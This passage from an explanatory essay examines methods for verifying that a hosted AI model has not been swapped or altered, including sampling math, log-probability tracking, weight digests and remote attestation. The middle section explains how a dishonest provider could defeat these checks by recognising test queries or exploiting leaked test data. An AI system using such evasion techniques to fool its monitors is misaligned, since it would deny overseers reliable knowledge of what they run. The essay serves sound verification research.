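where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If two tokens both score 5.00 and no other comes close, each appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model raises one score to 5.01. At a temperature of 0.001, that token is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so the model almost always chooses it.

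To find such inputs, the team sends random ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and say it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

Both methods can work without the original weights, but then they show only whether the service has changed since monitoring began. If the provider had already substituted another model, that model's answers would become the reference.

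### What testing the answers adds

A black-box check uses the interface that a provider must keep open to do business, so the customer needs no permission or special processor. It also tests the whole system that produces the answers. In 2025, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers to up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. In three incidents that year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. A digest of the weights can't reveal a fault in the surrounding software or a change to the system prompt.

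This advantage depends on the provider treating test queries like any others. Bai and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy provider may recognise them. They simulated an attacker who had obtained 1,000 of their test images and altered the model without changing its labels for those images. Detection fell to zero with the leaked images but by only about 10% with fresh ones.

That experiment doesn't cover a provider who recognises a test query and sends it to an intact copy of the model. Test queries are harder to recognise when they are natural-looking images, but a provider could easily spot a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour. Log probability tracking therefore seems better suited to finding accidents and unannounced updates than to catching a provider determined to cheat.

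### Whether the full-access case is solved

Le Merrer and Trédan's claim is correct for an exact copy when the verifier can read the weights in use and has a trustworthy reference. A digest then detects every change that their markers missed. The claim is less convincing once someone converts the model, runs it for a long time or puts it on a remote machine.

Anyone can download a quantized model and read all its weights, so conversion is a full-access case. Comparing those weights directly with the original's raises an alarm even after an honest conversion, and published files rarely include enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. Black-box checks don't solve this either, because a marker that responds to quantization will also respond to an honest conversion. Le Merrer and Trédan count quantization as an attack if the model's creator or operator didn't authorise it, although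 it raised the accuracy of one of their networks from 0.9849 to 0.9851.

To check a running model, the verifier needs repeated access to both the file and the model's memory. Calling the full-access case "solved" is fair for many servers, which can regularly compute full hashes, but too strong for small devices that have to rely on weaker checks.

A verifier checking a distant machine doesn't have full access, so the claim doesn't apply. The hardware behind remote attestation can make up for the missing access, but only if the operator cooperates. He et al. assume that the cloud service runs the model's code correctly, and they refer readers who doubt this to research on secure enclaves, which use similar hardware.
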